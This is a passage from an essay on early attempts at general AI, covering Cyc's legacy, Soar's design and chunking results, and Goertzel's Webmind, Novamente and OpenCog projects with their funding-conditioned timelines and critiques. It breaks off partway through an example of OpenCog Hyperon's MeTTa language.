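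Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the ambition to build a comprehensive, general-purpose store of knowledge like Cyc persists. Their group includes Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, who both worked on Cyc, and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University. Forbus's laboratory used Cyc's knowledge base for years of research on analogy and everyday physical reasoning, so the system had serious, if limited, use outside the company. By calling for a new resource, the group also accepts that Cyc did not become the common foundation Lenat had planned.

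Cycorp outlived its founder and in 2025 was still advertising explainable reasoning to businesses. Most of its technical documentation had been off the public web for about a decade. Liu wrote to the company that year to ask how large the knowledge base was, who now ran the technical work and whether anyone had tried Cyc on the standard tests, but got no reply.

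## Soar: one fixed architecture for all thinking

Lenat assumed that researchers already understood reasoning well enough and lacked only the knowledge to reason with. Allen Newell, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, started with reasoning itself. Around 1980 he and two of his students, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, began to design Soar, a cognitive architecture meant to support every kind of thinking with the same few mechanisms.

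*In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces Newell's work towards Soar to a Friday in November 1954, when he heard a talk about a program that recognised patterns and decided to spend his career on such systems. He thought the way to learn about them was to build them, and he was careful about what he promised. He wrote that it was "impossible to predict whether" the mechanisms in his first design, a chess program, would work. His 1957 doctoral thesis contained ideas that went into Soar 25 years later, including subgoals that a program creates as it needs them.

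### A few mechanisms for everything

Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, express the idea as the equation behaviour = architecture × content, where content means knowledge. Neither the architecture nor the knowledge produces any behaviour alone.

Newell's group wanted the architecture to be small. When Soar could not do something, the group first tried to do it with the existing mechanisms, and added a new one only if that failed. Other researchers preferred to build a separate module for each ability, because designers can tune a module to its job. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, granted that uniform systems tend to be weak and slow. They expected knowledge, either written by people or learned by Soar, to make up for this.

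*SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) set out eleven hypotheses behind the design. Two of them, that intelligence needs symbols and that it needs goals, were widely accepted in AI. The riskier ones took familiar ideas to an extreme by having Soar keep all its long-term knowledge as if-then rules, treat every task as a search, and learn everything in one way.

The search takes place in a problem space, which consists of the situations that can arise (states) and the moves that turn one situation into another (operators). In the eight puzzle, for example, eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three board with one empty square. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, sliding a tile into the empty square is an operator, and the goal is one particular arrangement. Soar treats routine work the same way, except that it already has the knowledge to choose the right operator at every step,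 so it doesn't need to search.

Soar moves through a problem space one decision at a time. Every rule whose conditions match the current situation fires. The results may cause more rules to match, and this continues until nothing new fires. These rules only suggest operators and add preferences, such as that one operator is better than another, whereas an ordinary expert system picks one rule and carries out its action. A fixed procedure then compares the preferences and selects a single operator, and further rules carry it out. Because Soar chooses only after all the matching rules have fired, everything it can immediately retrieve about the situation can affect the choice.

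Sometimes the preferences don't determine what Soar should do next. Two operators may tie, or no rule may suggest anything, or Soar may select an operator without having any rules that carry it out. The designers called this an impasse. Soar then creates a subgoal of finding the missing knowledge and works on it in another problem space, using the same decision cycle. If it gets stuck there too, it creates another subgoal below the first. Soar therefore needs no separate planning program to look ahead in a game. When it can't choose between moves, it tries them out in a subgoal.

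### One pitch, from impasse to rule

Lehman and colleagues trace the whole process with a model of a baseball pitcher. The pitcher has to get the batter out and can throw either a fastball or a curveball, which bends in flight. The batter is left-handed, and the day is sunny and windy.

1. One rule suggests a curve ball against any batter, and another suggests a fast ball against left-handers. Both fire. No rule prefers either pitch, so there is a tie.
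2. Soar creates the subgoal of breaking the tie. A rule that the modellers supplied proposes doing this by remembering earlier games, in a problem space called Recall. At the start, Recall contains only the two pitches.
3. Soar copies facts about the present game into Recall, one at a time and in random order. It happens to copy the facts about the batter first, and they match no memory.
4. Then it copies the weather. A left-handed batter and a windy day together match the stored memory of an earlier game, in which a fast ball led to a home run.
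5. Another rule prefers the alternative to any pitch that led to a home run. The curve ball now has a preference in its favour, and Soar selects it.

Soar learns at the moment the tie ends. It has kept a record of which rules fired in the subgoal and which facts each of them matched. Starting from the result, the preference for the curve ball, it works backwards through this record until it reaches facts that existed before the impasse. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action:

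```
IF    the task is pitching
      and both a curve ball and a fast ball are on offer
      and the batter is left-handed
      and it is windy
THEN  prefer the curve ball
```

The group called this chunking. The next time the same situation comes up, the new rule fires straight away and there is no tie to resolve.

The rule omits the batter's name and the sunshine because neither contributed to the result, so it applies to every left-hander on every windy day. Soar can generalise from a single experience, but one home run is very little evidence about wind and fast balls, and Lehman and colleagues admit that the rule may be too general. Chunking stores what the subgoal worked out, whether the reasoning was good or bad, and adds nothing to it. In this example, the modellers had written the rule that searches for memories, the memory itself and the rule about home runs.

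### Configuring computers again

By 1987 Soar had run on 13 standard puzzles and games, including tic-tac-toe and the Towers of Hanoi. The researchers had also used it to rebuild parts of larger programs. The most substantial was R1, Digital Equipment Corporation's expert system, which had about 3,300 rules and a database of more than 7,000 components. The Soar version at first covered about 16% of what R1 did, and later about 25%.

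R1 mostly recognised what to do next and searched very little. The researchers gave Soar only the basic physical operations, such as putting a module into a slot, and the requirements for a finished computer, so it had to search for a configuration. They tried one small order on three versions, which differed in how many rules of thumb people had added to guide the search.

| Hand-written search rules | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Rules learned | Decisions on a repeat run |
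|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

The most interesting result, in the second and third columns, is that chunking cut the work on a first attempt by 72% with no help from people, so rules that Soar learned early in the job were useful later in the same job. The seven decisions on the repeat run are less impressive because Soar had just completed the identical order and stored the answers.

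In a larger trial, the researchers ran the fuller version on 15 typical orders and found that much of the gain depended on repetition. On average, an order took 14% fewer decisions while Soar was learning from it and 49% fewer when Soar did it again. After a second round of learning and another repeat, the reduction was 84%. This version already needed little search, so learning could improve it less than the first one. Learning from one order barely helped with the others. Sometimes it hurt, because an over-general rule sent the search in the wrong direction.

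How well learned rules transfer also depends on how people describe the task. In another experiment, Soar learned to solve the eight puzzle by putting the tiles in place one after another, a method that requires 35 sequences of moves. Storing every sequence separately would have taken 170 rules, but Soar needed 112 because some rules served several sequences. When the researchers changed the description of the board to record each tile's position relative to its neighbours and to its proper place, Soar needed only 61 rules. Soar did not find the better description itself, and Laird and colleagues listed the creation of new representations among the abilities it still lacked.

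### When learning slows the program down

The table counts decisions, but each decision can take longer as Soar learns. Suppose a learned rule tests whether a chain of six roads connects two towns, and three roads lead onward from every town. To apply the rule, the program may have to examine 3⁶ = 729 possible routes. The subgoal that produced the rule may have tried only a few, because preferences guided its search, but matching has no such guidance and looks for every combination that fits. Since Soar doesn't choose an operator until all matching rules have fired, one slow rule delays the whole system.

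Newell's group called such rules expensive chunks. The growing number of rules was a separate problem, even if each one took little computation to match. Rosenbloom and colleagues reported about ten decisions a second on the workstations of the time, too slow for tasks that needed a lot of search or very large amounts of knowledge. An attempt to spread the matching over the thousands of processors of a Connection Machine, an early parallel computer, failed because the memory it required could grow exponentially. The group had found a way to guarantee that the computation needed to match a rule would grow no faster than its number of conditions. They expected to solve the remaining speed problems "in the near future".

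Accounts written much later are favourable. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, reports that Soar can make a decision within about 50 milliseconds, the pace he considers necessary for acting in real time, even with millions of items in its long-term memories. His group had recently rewritten chunking from scratch and found in tests that learning a rule took far less time than the rule saved. Soar still does not learn chunks from subgoals in which it chose between operators by numerical estimates of their value, because the same subgoal might have a different result another time.

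### A theory of the human mind

Newell also meant Soar to explain how people think. Psychologists had found many regularities in behaviour, such as how long it takes to move a pointer to a target or to check whether an item was on a memorised list. They usually explained each with its own small theory. Newell objected that a single mind produces all of these regularities, so the theories have to fit together, and that the only way to find out whether they did was to try to build a single theory that covered them all. He made this argument in lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in the book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), and proposed Soar as his candidate for such a theory.

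The group connected Soar to human behaviour by matching its operations to human times for the same steps. Retrieving a piece of knowledge takes about a hundredth of a second, the simplest deliberate choice about a tenth, and a short sequence of choices about a second. A Soar model of a task therefore gives a rough prediction of how long a person would need for it.

Practice was their main example of a regularity. The time people take over a task falls with repetition according to a power law, T = B·N^(−α), where N is the number of times they have done it, B is the time the first attempt took, and α is a constant for the task. If α is 0.4, every doubling of practice cuts the time by about 24%, so improvement is fast at first and then slow. Chunking produces a similar pattern because rules for small pieces of a task apply often and help early on, while rules for large pieces apply only when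 a whole complicated situation recurs. But this match is weak evidence for Soar, because the researchers had built a model of human practice to reproduce the power law and later turned that model into Soar's learning mechanism.

Other models were tested on findings that had played no part in Soar's design. NL-Soar reproduced the trouble people have with some grammatical sentences. Readers easily understand "Without her contributions we failed" but usually take "Without her contributions failed to come in" for an error. A more recent model, by Jule Schatz in Laird's group, was tested on word-association problems, such as finding the word that links "swiss", "cake" and "cottage" ("cheese"). The model's results accounted for 98% of the variation in how hard people found the problems, though this was partly due to the large existing collections of word associations it used.

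The most thorough criticism came from the psychologists Cooper and Shallice (1995) in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*. They called the work impressive but concluded that its methods were insecure, that it did not specify its psychological claims well enough, and that it failed under close empirical testing. They thought Newell had not answered the difficulties that made the grand theories of psychology fail in the 1930s. They also pointed out that any theory written as a program cannot run until somebody has fixed every detail, including many on which the theory takes no position. When the program's output matches human data, or fails to, it is hard to know whether the theory or one of those details is responsible.

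The following year, Lehman and colleagues discussed a closely related worry: how much Soar explains if it allows many ways to organise the same knowledge. They looked to combined models to limit this freedom. One example, a model of the NASA official who directs a space shuttle's launch tests, used NL-Soar to understand speech. NL-Soar builds up meaning word by word, so the rest of the model could not wait for a sentence to end, and NL-Soar had to change so that it could work while the model did other things. Such constraints reduce the modellers' freedom but do not show that the shared assumptions are true, and Lehman and colleagues wrote that a full unified theory was still a long way off.

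Some of Newell's programme has spread beyond Soar. Laird says that similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a newer system called Sigma led to the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract specification for architectures meant to resemble the human mind. He published it in 2017 with Rosenbloom, who built Sigma, and Christian Lebiere, who worked on ACT-R. The agreement among the three systems is not strong support for the model, because they are not independent. Rosenbloom had helped design Soar, and Soar's method for retrieving facts comes from ACT-R.

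### Simulated pilots

The largest Soar programs flew aircraft in military simulations. Work on TacAir-Soar began in 1992, and by 1997 the program could carry out most of the missions the American military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. Its simulated pilots tracked the situation around them, coordinated with people and with each other, and accepted new orders in flight. A companion program, RWA-Soar, flew helicopters.

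*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar's biggest test, a training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War 1997. The exercise ran for 48 hours without a break, and the program flew every American fixed-wing aircraft in it. A navy centre and an air force laboratory installed TacAir-Soar, and a company, Soar Technology, set out to bring it into wider military use.

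TacAir-Soar is good evidence that one architecture can combine planning, quick reactions and communication over a long period. It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because its more than 8,000 rules, over twice as many as R1 had in the mid-1980s, concern one occupation. Jones and colleagues described the advance as mainly one of scale and integration.

### A long programme with no deadline

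Soar's founders do not seem to have predicted when human-level AI would arrive. In 1987 they wrote that Soar was a general intelligence "only in part", listed what it lacked, and said there was no assurance that the design was complete or stable. Four years later, Rosenbloom and colleagues wrote that testing how much of general intelligence an architecture can cover takes a long-term commitment by a large research group. They said much of the work would be repeating classic results in Soar, and that the system would approach general intelligence gradually. By 1996 more than 100 researchers around the world were working on Soar. Much of the funding came from American military research agencies.

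They did make smaller predictions, one of which is a fair test of the central idea. In 1987 Laird and colleagues expected to add most of the missing abilities without major extensions to the architecture, but by 2022 it had several. Besides its rules, Soar had separate memories for facts and past experiences, and a component for handling images and three-dimensional space. It also used reinforcement learning to tune its choices, adjusting the estimated value of an action according to the rewards that followed. Facts needed their own memory partly because keeping them all in short-term memory would have slowed the matching of rules.

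Soar has given up two of its original hypotheses, that rules hold all long-term knowledge and that chunking is the only way of learning. The founders had acknowledged that this might happen, and Soar still has few mechanisms. But they underestimated how many a general system would need, although they never published an underestimate of how long the work would take.

Laird's own assessment after 40 years is harsher than the early papers. He rated Soar on 15 abilities, nine of them from a list that Newell drew up in 1990. Eight got a "yes", five got a "partial", and two, a sense of self and common sense, got a "no". He left open whether Soar lacks common sense merely because it is missing the kind of knowledge that Lenat's staff wrote down, or because its memories and learning methods could not handle that knowledge. Newell had given Soar a "yes" for learning from experience, but Laird lowered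 this to "partial" because Soar programs do not learn new tasks from scratch.

He also doubted the scoring, because the group had tended to treat a few successful examples of an ability as proof that Soar had it in general. He thought a harsher judge would rate many of the items "partial" at best.

Laird's main example is Rosie, a program that learns new tasks from instructions in simple English. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including the rules, the goals and what a word like "captured" means in a particular game. It has also run on mobile robots, where it learned to fetch and deliver things. But Rosie doesn't get far without close human guidance, because it can't form new abstract concepts on its own. Laird thought Soar most lacked a way to build itself up from its architecture and some starting knowledge into a capable agent across many kinds of task.

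## Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog: assembling a mind from parts

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, thought a mind needed many different mechanisms that shared a memory and helped one another, whereas Newell's group tried to get every mental ability out of a few. He dates his design to about 1996. He developed it at the companies Webmind (until 2001) and then Novamente, and from 2008 in an open-source project, OpenCog. He repeatedly forecast success, nearly always on the condition that someone funded the work.

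Lenat's method had never appealed to Goertzel. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes a talk in which he recalled that when he first encountered rule-based AI, typing in all the knowledge a mind needs seemed absurd. When he began to program, he saw that researchers did it because getting a self-organising program to do anything useful was immensely hard.

### One network, many processes

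In the 1990s Goertzel wrote four academic books about the mind as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. By his own account, he failed to turn this into a rigorous mathematical theory, and the ideas were more useful for ruling out designs than for producing one. The design came later and changed names several times. Its best-documented version is CogPrime, which Goertzel (2012) presented as a plan for a program with human-level general intelligence. OpenCog is the software framework in which his team was building it.

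CogPrime keeps its knowledge in a network called the Atomspace. A node might stand for "terrier" or "ball", and a link for a relation between nodes, such as "is a kind of". A link can join more than two nodes and can point to other links, so the network can hold statements about other statements. Nodes and links also carry numbers, such as the probability of a statement and the amount of attention it deserves. Separate processes read from the network and write their results back into it.

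| Kind of knowledge | Process responsible for it |
|---|---|
| Facts and beliefs | Inference with probabilities |
| Skills, stored as small programs | Evolutionary search, which varies the best programs found so far and tests the results |
| Remembered or imagined events | A simulated world inside the system |
| Sights and movements | A deep learning system |
| What to think about next | An artificial economy, in which useful items earn attention |
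| Goals | Explicit statements that compete for attention in the same economy |

The inference process shows how definite some of these parts were. Suppose the network records that 90% of terriers are pets and that 80% of pet dogs sleep indoors. It also records that half of all dogs are pets and half of all dogs sleep indoors. To estimate how many terriers sleep indoors, the program first needs the figure for dogs that aren't pets. Pets that sleep indoors make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all dogs. The other indoor sleepers are therefore 10% of all dogs, which is a fifth of the non-pets. The estimate follows:

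P(indoors | terrier) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The calculation assumes that, once we know whether a dog is a pet, being a terrier makes no further difference. This assumption is often false, but it lets the program chain uncertain facts together without a person supplying every combination.

Goertzel expected each process to run into a combinatorial explosion, a number of possibilities that grows too fast to search. For example, a simulated robot learning to fetch a ball might have ten basic actions, such as walking to an object or picking it up. If the job takes six actions, there are 10⁶, or a million, possible sequences, and testing them all at ten seconds each would take about 116 days. Evolutionary search usually does better by building on partial successes, but it can't do this if the teacher rewards only a finished fetch. CogPrime could then use inference, which might work out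 from known facts that the robot has to reach the ball before picking it up and hold on to it while walking back. If this settles three of the six actions, a thousand sequences remain, and testing them would take less than three hours.

Goertzel called this mutual help cognitive synergy, and thought it was the main thing AI still lacked. He compared the parts of a mind to the organs of the body, which evolution has adapted to one another. Researchers had developed inference, evolutionary search and the rest separately, on different principles and for different tasks, so getting them to work well together took a great deal of care.

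Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, tried to make the idea exact. He defined what it means for a process to be stuck, and called two processes synergetic if they can help each other when that happens. Put simply, when process A is stuck, turning to process B pays off if

cost of translating the problem for B + cost of B's work + cost of translating the answer back < cost of A continuing alone.

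He hoped this would lead to theorems about synergy and general intelligence, and to a way of judging how much synergy a design has. By then he had been working on the design for about twenty years. He had therefore made his forecasts of success before he had any way to measure the property he considered decisive.

### A company in the Internet bubble

Goertzel built a first prototype in 1994, but it did little except use up the computer's memory. The Internet seemed to offer a solution, because each connected machine could act as a neuron or a group of neurons. In early 1998 he and five co-founders received a few months' seed money from the family of one co-founder, the former Wall Street analyst Lisa Pazer. Until the thinking machine was ready, they planned to support themselves by selling software that used the news to predict financial markets.

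Goertzel told Webmind's story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), a week after the company closed. He admits mistakes, but no outsider has checked his technical claims. The company nearly ran out of money several times in the first year. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in wealthy readers as investors, a friend made a large loan, and a small Chicago venture firm invested early in 1999. One of the firm's partners recommended investing in Webmind because, even if it failed, the investor would have a good story about a swindle to tell at cocktail parties.

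Experiments with the first version showed that running the software across many computers was a large job in itself, and that a clever system would need billions of agents rather than a small group. During 1999 the team turned to more specialised agents, in separate modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. It also borrowed heavily from the reasoning system of Pei Wang, its first paid employee. One process found loose associations, which guided the reasoning. Evolutionary search then proposed new concepts, and reasoning judged them. Goertzel thought real intelligence was "just around the corner".

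The growing variety of agents strained the code, and Goertzel asked the company's Brazilian office to rewrite the core from scratch. Cassio Pennachin, whom he had hired as a 21-year-old student the year before, led the work through the autumn of 1999 and early 2000. At its peak the company had 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil. Goertzel wrote that it should have been obvious from the start that the machine might take several years, but that the managers were only then realising it.

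Language was the worst difficulty. The team first tried to get Webmind to learn it by extracting patterns from texts, which did not work very well, and then turned to rules written by linguists. Two decades later, learning from patterns in text succeeded with vastly more text and computing power. At the time, the Webmind team could not tell whether the method was wrong or their computers were too small. Goertzel had wondered the same thing about his own programs in the early 1990s.

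Since written rules could not adapt by themselves, the team also planned a stage in which the system would learn from experience. "Baby Webmind" would act in a simple world of files and directories and learn words from what it did there. It would understand talk of moving house by analogy with moving a file from one directory to another. The company closed before the team got this part working.

By late 2000 Goertzel regarded the design as finished. He could explain how it accounted for every aspect of the mind covered in any cognitive science textbook. At the start of 2001 the team completed version 0.5 of what it called the AI Engine, the first version in which all the modules worked together. It held millions of nodes and billions of links, and the next step was to teach it.

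### Hundreds of settings

The team could not begin the teaching, partly because version 0.5 had hundreds of parameters that somebody had to set by hand. These parameters controlled such things as how speculative the inferences were, the spread of associations, the simulated evolution and the traffic between computers. The best value of one depended on the values of others.

A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a tester scores the system's answers out of ten under two settings for association and two for inference:

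| | Cautious inference | Bold inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow association** | 5 | 4 |
| **Wide association** | 3 | 9 |

A tester who starts with narrow association and cautious inference, and changes one setting at a time, sees the score fall from 5 to 4 or 3. The tester concludes that the starting point was best and never tries the combination that scores 9.

Trying every combination avoids this mistake but quickly becomes impossible. Ten parameters with three settings each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which one copy of the system would need almost seven years to test at an hour per trial. A hundred such parameters give about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

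Engineers have methods that need fewer trials, such as sampling combinations of settings at random and searching near the best ones. These methods still require many quick trials and a dependable score, and Goertzel's team could not run trials quickly enough. He reported that the system was "hundreds of times too slow to even seriously teach it". At that speed, an experiment that should take an hour would take more than a week. He also noted that evolution had needed millions of years to tune the comparable quantities in the brain, such as chemical concentrations.

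Neural networks have far more parameters than Webmind had, but their makers can tune them all by back-propagation. That method requires a single measure of error that varies smoothly with small changes to any parameter. Webmind combined logical inference, simulated evolution and messages between machines, so its engineers had no comparable way to calculate which parameters to change.

Goertzel thought the slowness could be fixed. The system had more than 750,000 lines of Java. One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of the thinking process in about 5,000 lines of C, and Goertzel expected the changes under way to speed the system up by several orders of magnitude. Most of the Java remained useful for supporting jobs, such as balancing work among computers. Goertzel had started the company with little experience of large software, and much of the effort had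 gone into this supporting code rather than into the theory of mind.

### Three-quarters finished

Webmind sold software, but its products used only parts of its AI Engine because the whole engine was too slow. Goertzel considered the Market Predictor's forecasts good, but it was hard to sell because investors had heard too many such claims. A second product sorted documents into categories. Goertzel reported 98% accuracy, compared with 40% to 60% for competitors, and its few customers included the American office of a large Swiss bank. The engineers also exported lists of related words and concepts from the AI Engine and used them like a thesaurus to improve searches.

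In the summer of 2000, an overseas media company agreed to invest but pulled out after eight months of negotiation. A replacement round fell through after news of a scandal involving one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, and Goertzel wrote that it left behind a thinking machine that was "¾ finished".

It's not clear what that fraction measures. The team had designed every module and written most of the code, but it had not seen whether the system could learn from teaching, which was how it was supposed to become intelligent. Goertzel compared the engine to a rocket that needed only its nosecone. In the same passage he imagined an investor replying that the engineers would then have to rebuild something else.

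Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and too little time. In hindsight he wished he had started with five years of funding, as makers of new computer chips sometimes do. He also cited Cyc as proof that a company could survive slow progress, since it had kept going with, he thought, little to show for it. A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working without pay. Others, including future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, went elsewhere.

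### From Novamente to OpenCog

The group's next system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, kept Webmind's philosophy but reorganised the software. Webmind's outer loop went through the agents one by one, each doing its own share of the processing, whereas Novamente's went through processes such as inference, which worked on nodes and links in the Atomspace. The change suited ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor separate. Goertzel thought Webmind's arrangement would have been ideal for a parallel computer like the Connection Machine, where each processor could run its own agents.

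Novamente had much less money than Webmind. Goertzel (2007), in *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, called it a spare-time project that had recently gained three full-time staff. The company made its money by building language and biology software for customers such as the National Institutes of Health and the US Army's intelligence command. According to Lifeboat's profile *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a related firm called Biomind licensed software for analysing biological data to one of the National Institutes of Health and to the Centers for Disease Control. Novamente's customers needed fairly simple pattern-finding, and none of them wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself.

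The staff also built a simulated baby, which controlled a humanoid figure in a video-game world. A human teacher controlled a second figure and could type messages to the baby. The first lessons were fetch and object permanence, the understanding that a hidden thing still exists. Goertzel expected the baby to learn everything from experience and get steadily smarter, but in 2007 the world was still buggy and the figure walked awkwardly.

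In 2008 the company released large parts of the code as OpenCog. Volunteers, a small team in Hong Kong and students at Xiamen University in China then worked on it. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, by Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, describes its use in 2011 to control animated figures and robots. OpenCog code also went into a virtual dog that played fetch, financial and genetics software, and work with Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia. These projects show that the software was usable, but they don't test the claim about general intelligence, because each used only some of its parts.

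Goertzel considered the thinking machine three-quarters finished in 2001. In early 2007 he said the team had implemented perhaps 40% of the design, and in 2010 he gave about the same figure, depending on how one measured it. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the Novamente team had restructured the software and the design had grown, but they suggest that the total work required kept rising as the team learned more. Goertzel warned in 2010 that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of its abilities. Apart from the core infrastructure, the company had mostly built the parts that its paying projects needed.

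### Forecasts with a price

Goertzel tied most of his dates to money or effort. In the 2007 talk, he said that predicting what will happen is much easier than predicting when, and that even Microsoft couldn't predict how long the next version of Windows would take. He then suggested 2020 for powerful AGI, partly because the number had "a nice ring to it". The "Singularity" in the table is when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

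| When Goertzel forecast it | What he expected | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2005 and 2009 | An 80% chance of success within ten years | $3 million a year |
| 2006 | A "positive Singularity" in ten years | That people really tried |
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI by 2020, or in five years with Novamente | A concerted effort to fund the field; for the earlier date, enough money for Novamente and no setbacks |
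| 2009 | Seven years left of the ten | The same as in 2006 |
| About 2010 | Human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years | Adequate funding |
| 2010 | An "AGI toddler" in about five years | 33 people and $5 million a year |
| 2011 | Human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021 | Funding and progress as planned |
| 2024 | Human-level AGI in 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | None; a forecast for the whole field |

The 2006 and 2009 entries come from The New Atlantis (2009), whose sceptical correspondent heard Goertzel speak at a conference that year. Both give 2016, so he did not move the date that time. The last entry comes from Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. By then many others in the field were giving similar dates.

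The 2010 budget is the most detailed estimate from any of these projects of what AGI would cost. Goertzel wanted ten AI programmers, five programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many computers, five people for robotics, five for the virtual world, and five for testing, administration, project management and documentation. He, Pennachin and a business manager brought the total to 33. At $130,000 each, salaries and overheads came to about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million in the United States, or $10 million to $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China.

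This money would pay for a "toddler", a system with roughly a young child's general abilities in a virtual or robotic body. Goertzel said this might take three years or as long as eight. When a reader asked about the later stages, he said that going from the toddler to a machine capable of Nobel-prize science might not take much longer. He gave no budget for that step.

Goertzel's proposed team of 33 people working for five years amounts to 165 person-years, close to the 150 that Lenat's team had estimated for copying an encyclopedia into Cyc. Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years. Webmind's AI research group had been larger than Goertzel's proposed team, with 45 people, but only for part of its three years. Goertzel argued that he needed no more than this because the design already existed and the remaining problems were hard but solvable, each about the size of a doctoral thesis.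 He conceded that there were several such problems, and that time is hard to estimate for any software project, especially one that depends on research.

His estimates of the money needed varied widely. In an online discussion around 2010, he wrote that $10 million a year for a decade, or $100 million in total, would be ample. He also thought that, with care and luck, $1.5 million a year might be enough to move at full speed and achieve "amazing results" in as little as three years, for a total of $4.5 million. Nobody supplied either sum, so there is no evidence about which estimate was closer.

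Goertzel's colleagues were less optimistic. One of OpenCog's developers, defending the roadmap against a sceptic, put its chance of being right at about 12%, which he considered ambitious but not extraordinary. Another thought it unrealistic to name an exact number of years, but doubted that the work would take more than 20 with adequate funding. Goertzel said it didn't matter whether they agreed with his dates. He would still think the work worth doing if his estimate was wrong by a factor of five, though a factor of ten would make him hesitate.

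He understood why investors held back. A rich person who asked an AI professor would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away, and almost nobody would read a 900-page book about the design. He concluded that OpenCog needed a demonstration as startling as the launch of Sputnik, but building one required the money it was meant to attract.

### Boxes and arrows

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought such projects had a deeper problem than a lack of money. In a 2008 essay, *Dreams of AI Design*, he attacked plans made up of boxes with meaningful labels, connected by arrows. He did not name Goertzel or Novamente, but CogPrime is open to the same criticism.

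Yudkowsky argued that when a box in such a plan is labelled "contemplation", readers draw on their own experience of being contemplative and feel able to predict what the box will do. But the prediction comes from the reader's own brain, which the computer doesn't have. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood and that this made humans calmer than other animals. A builder who believed him would try to make computers contemplative by cooling them. Yudkowsky thought it was no better to say that contemplation "emerges" from many simple neurons, since this still gives nobody a way to work out what the system will do.

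A real explanation, for Yudkowsky, replaces the mental word with something that has no mind in it. It is easy to say that evidence is whatever justifies a belief, but a machine can do nothing with that. Bayes's theorem is different:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is evidence, and a machine can calculate how probable H is after observing E. Similarly, a chess program can search through its possible moves and the opponent's replies and choose the move whose worst outcome is best, whereas the instruction "make good moves" doesn't help someone write the program. Yudkowsky advised investors to ask what a proposed AI does and why it would work, and to reject any answer that uses humans as the example.

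Most of CogPrime's individual parts survive this objection. The estimate about terriers is the sort of calculation Yudkowsky approved of, and any programmer can run an evolutionary search. The weakness is in the claim that the parts will produce a mind. Goertzel's 2012 case for the design rests on 14 claims, such as that probabilistic logic is a good way to handle facts. He wrote that a reader who accepted them should probably accept the approach as viable. Another of the claims is that the right parts, given suitable experience, will develop structures such as a model of the system itself. He did not derive this outcome from how the parts work, and he called his argument for the whole design qualitative. His textbook test of 2000 has the same gap, because a system could have a component for every aspect of the mind and still not be a mind.

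Yudkowsky's standard may also be too strict. In the same essay he mocked people who build a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and are shocked when nothing much happens. Very large neural networks later became the most general AI systems anyone had built, although nobody could have explained in advance why they would acquire such a range of abilities. Their builders made progress without that explanation because they could measure an error that fell predictably as they added compute and data. Goertzel had no such measure for OpenCog, so he had neither a derivation nor a trend to support his dates.

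Another critic argued in an online discussion that OpenCog could succeed only if some AGI program was simple enough to write with existing software tools and this team had the right idea of how to build it. He thought the first condition was improbable, the second even more so, and both together vanishingly unlikely. One of the developers replied that nobody would ever have better tools if everyone waited for them.

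Goertzel attributed the missed dates to a lack of adequate funding and said that, as far as he could recall, he had always made his forecasts conditional on getting it. He admitted that he had neither a proof that the design would work nor a rigorous calculation behind the timing, but he denied making any simple error of reasoning. The staffing supports his claim about funding. Novamente had three full-time people in 2007, and in 2010 OpenCog had possible funding for a handful of people, against the 33 he had asked for. The forecasts for those two projects are therefore untested, since a prediction of five years from the date of funding can be neither confirmed nor refuted if the funding never arrives.

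Unlike the other projects, Webmind had money for about three years. Within the first year, Goertzel wrote that real machine intelligence was taking longer than he had projected, and by the end of 2000 he had said at least twice that the system was almost finished. It then turned out to be far too slow and too hard to tune. More money would have paid for more work on both problems, but the founders had not foreseen either at the start.

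Yudkowsky did not want Goertzel to get the money. In January 2005 he wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". He was objecting to the goals such a machine might have, which the two men argued about for years.

### Starting again with Hyperon

By about 2020, a year before the roadmap's final date, OpenCog's developers had begun to consider rebuilding the system almost from scratch. Goertzel and colleagues say it was hard to scale up and use. Two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a standard deep learning library, but OpenCog was considerably slower than the neural networks it was supposed to work with. In terms of Goertzel's inequality, translating between the parts took too many resources.

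The replacement is called OpenCog Hyperon. It keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves pieces of the network. A short example looks like this:

```
(Rex is a dog)
(Tom is a cat)
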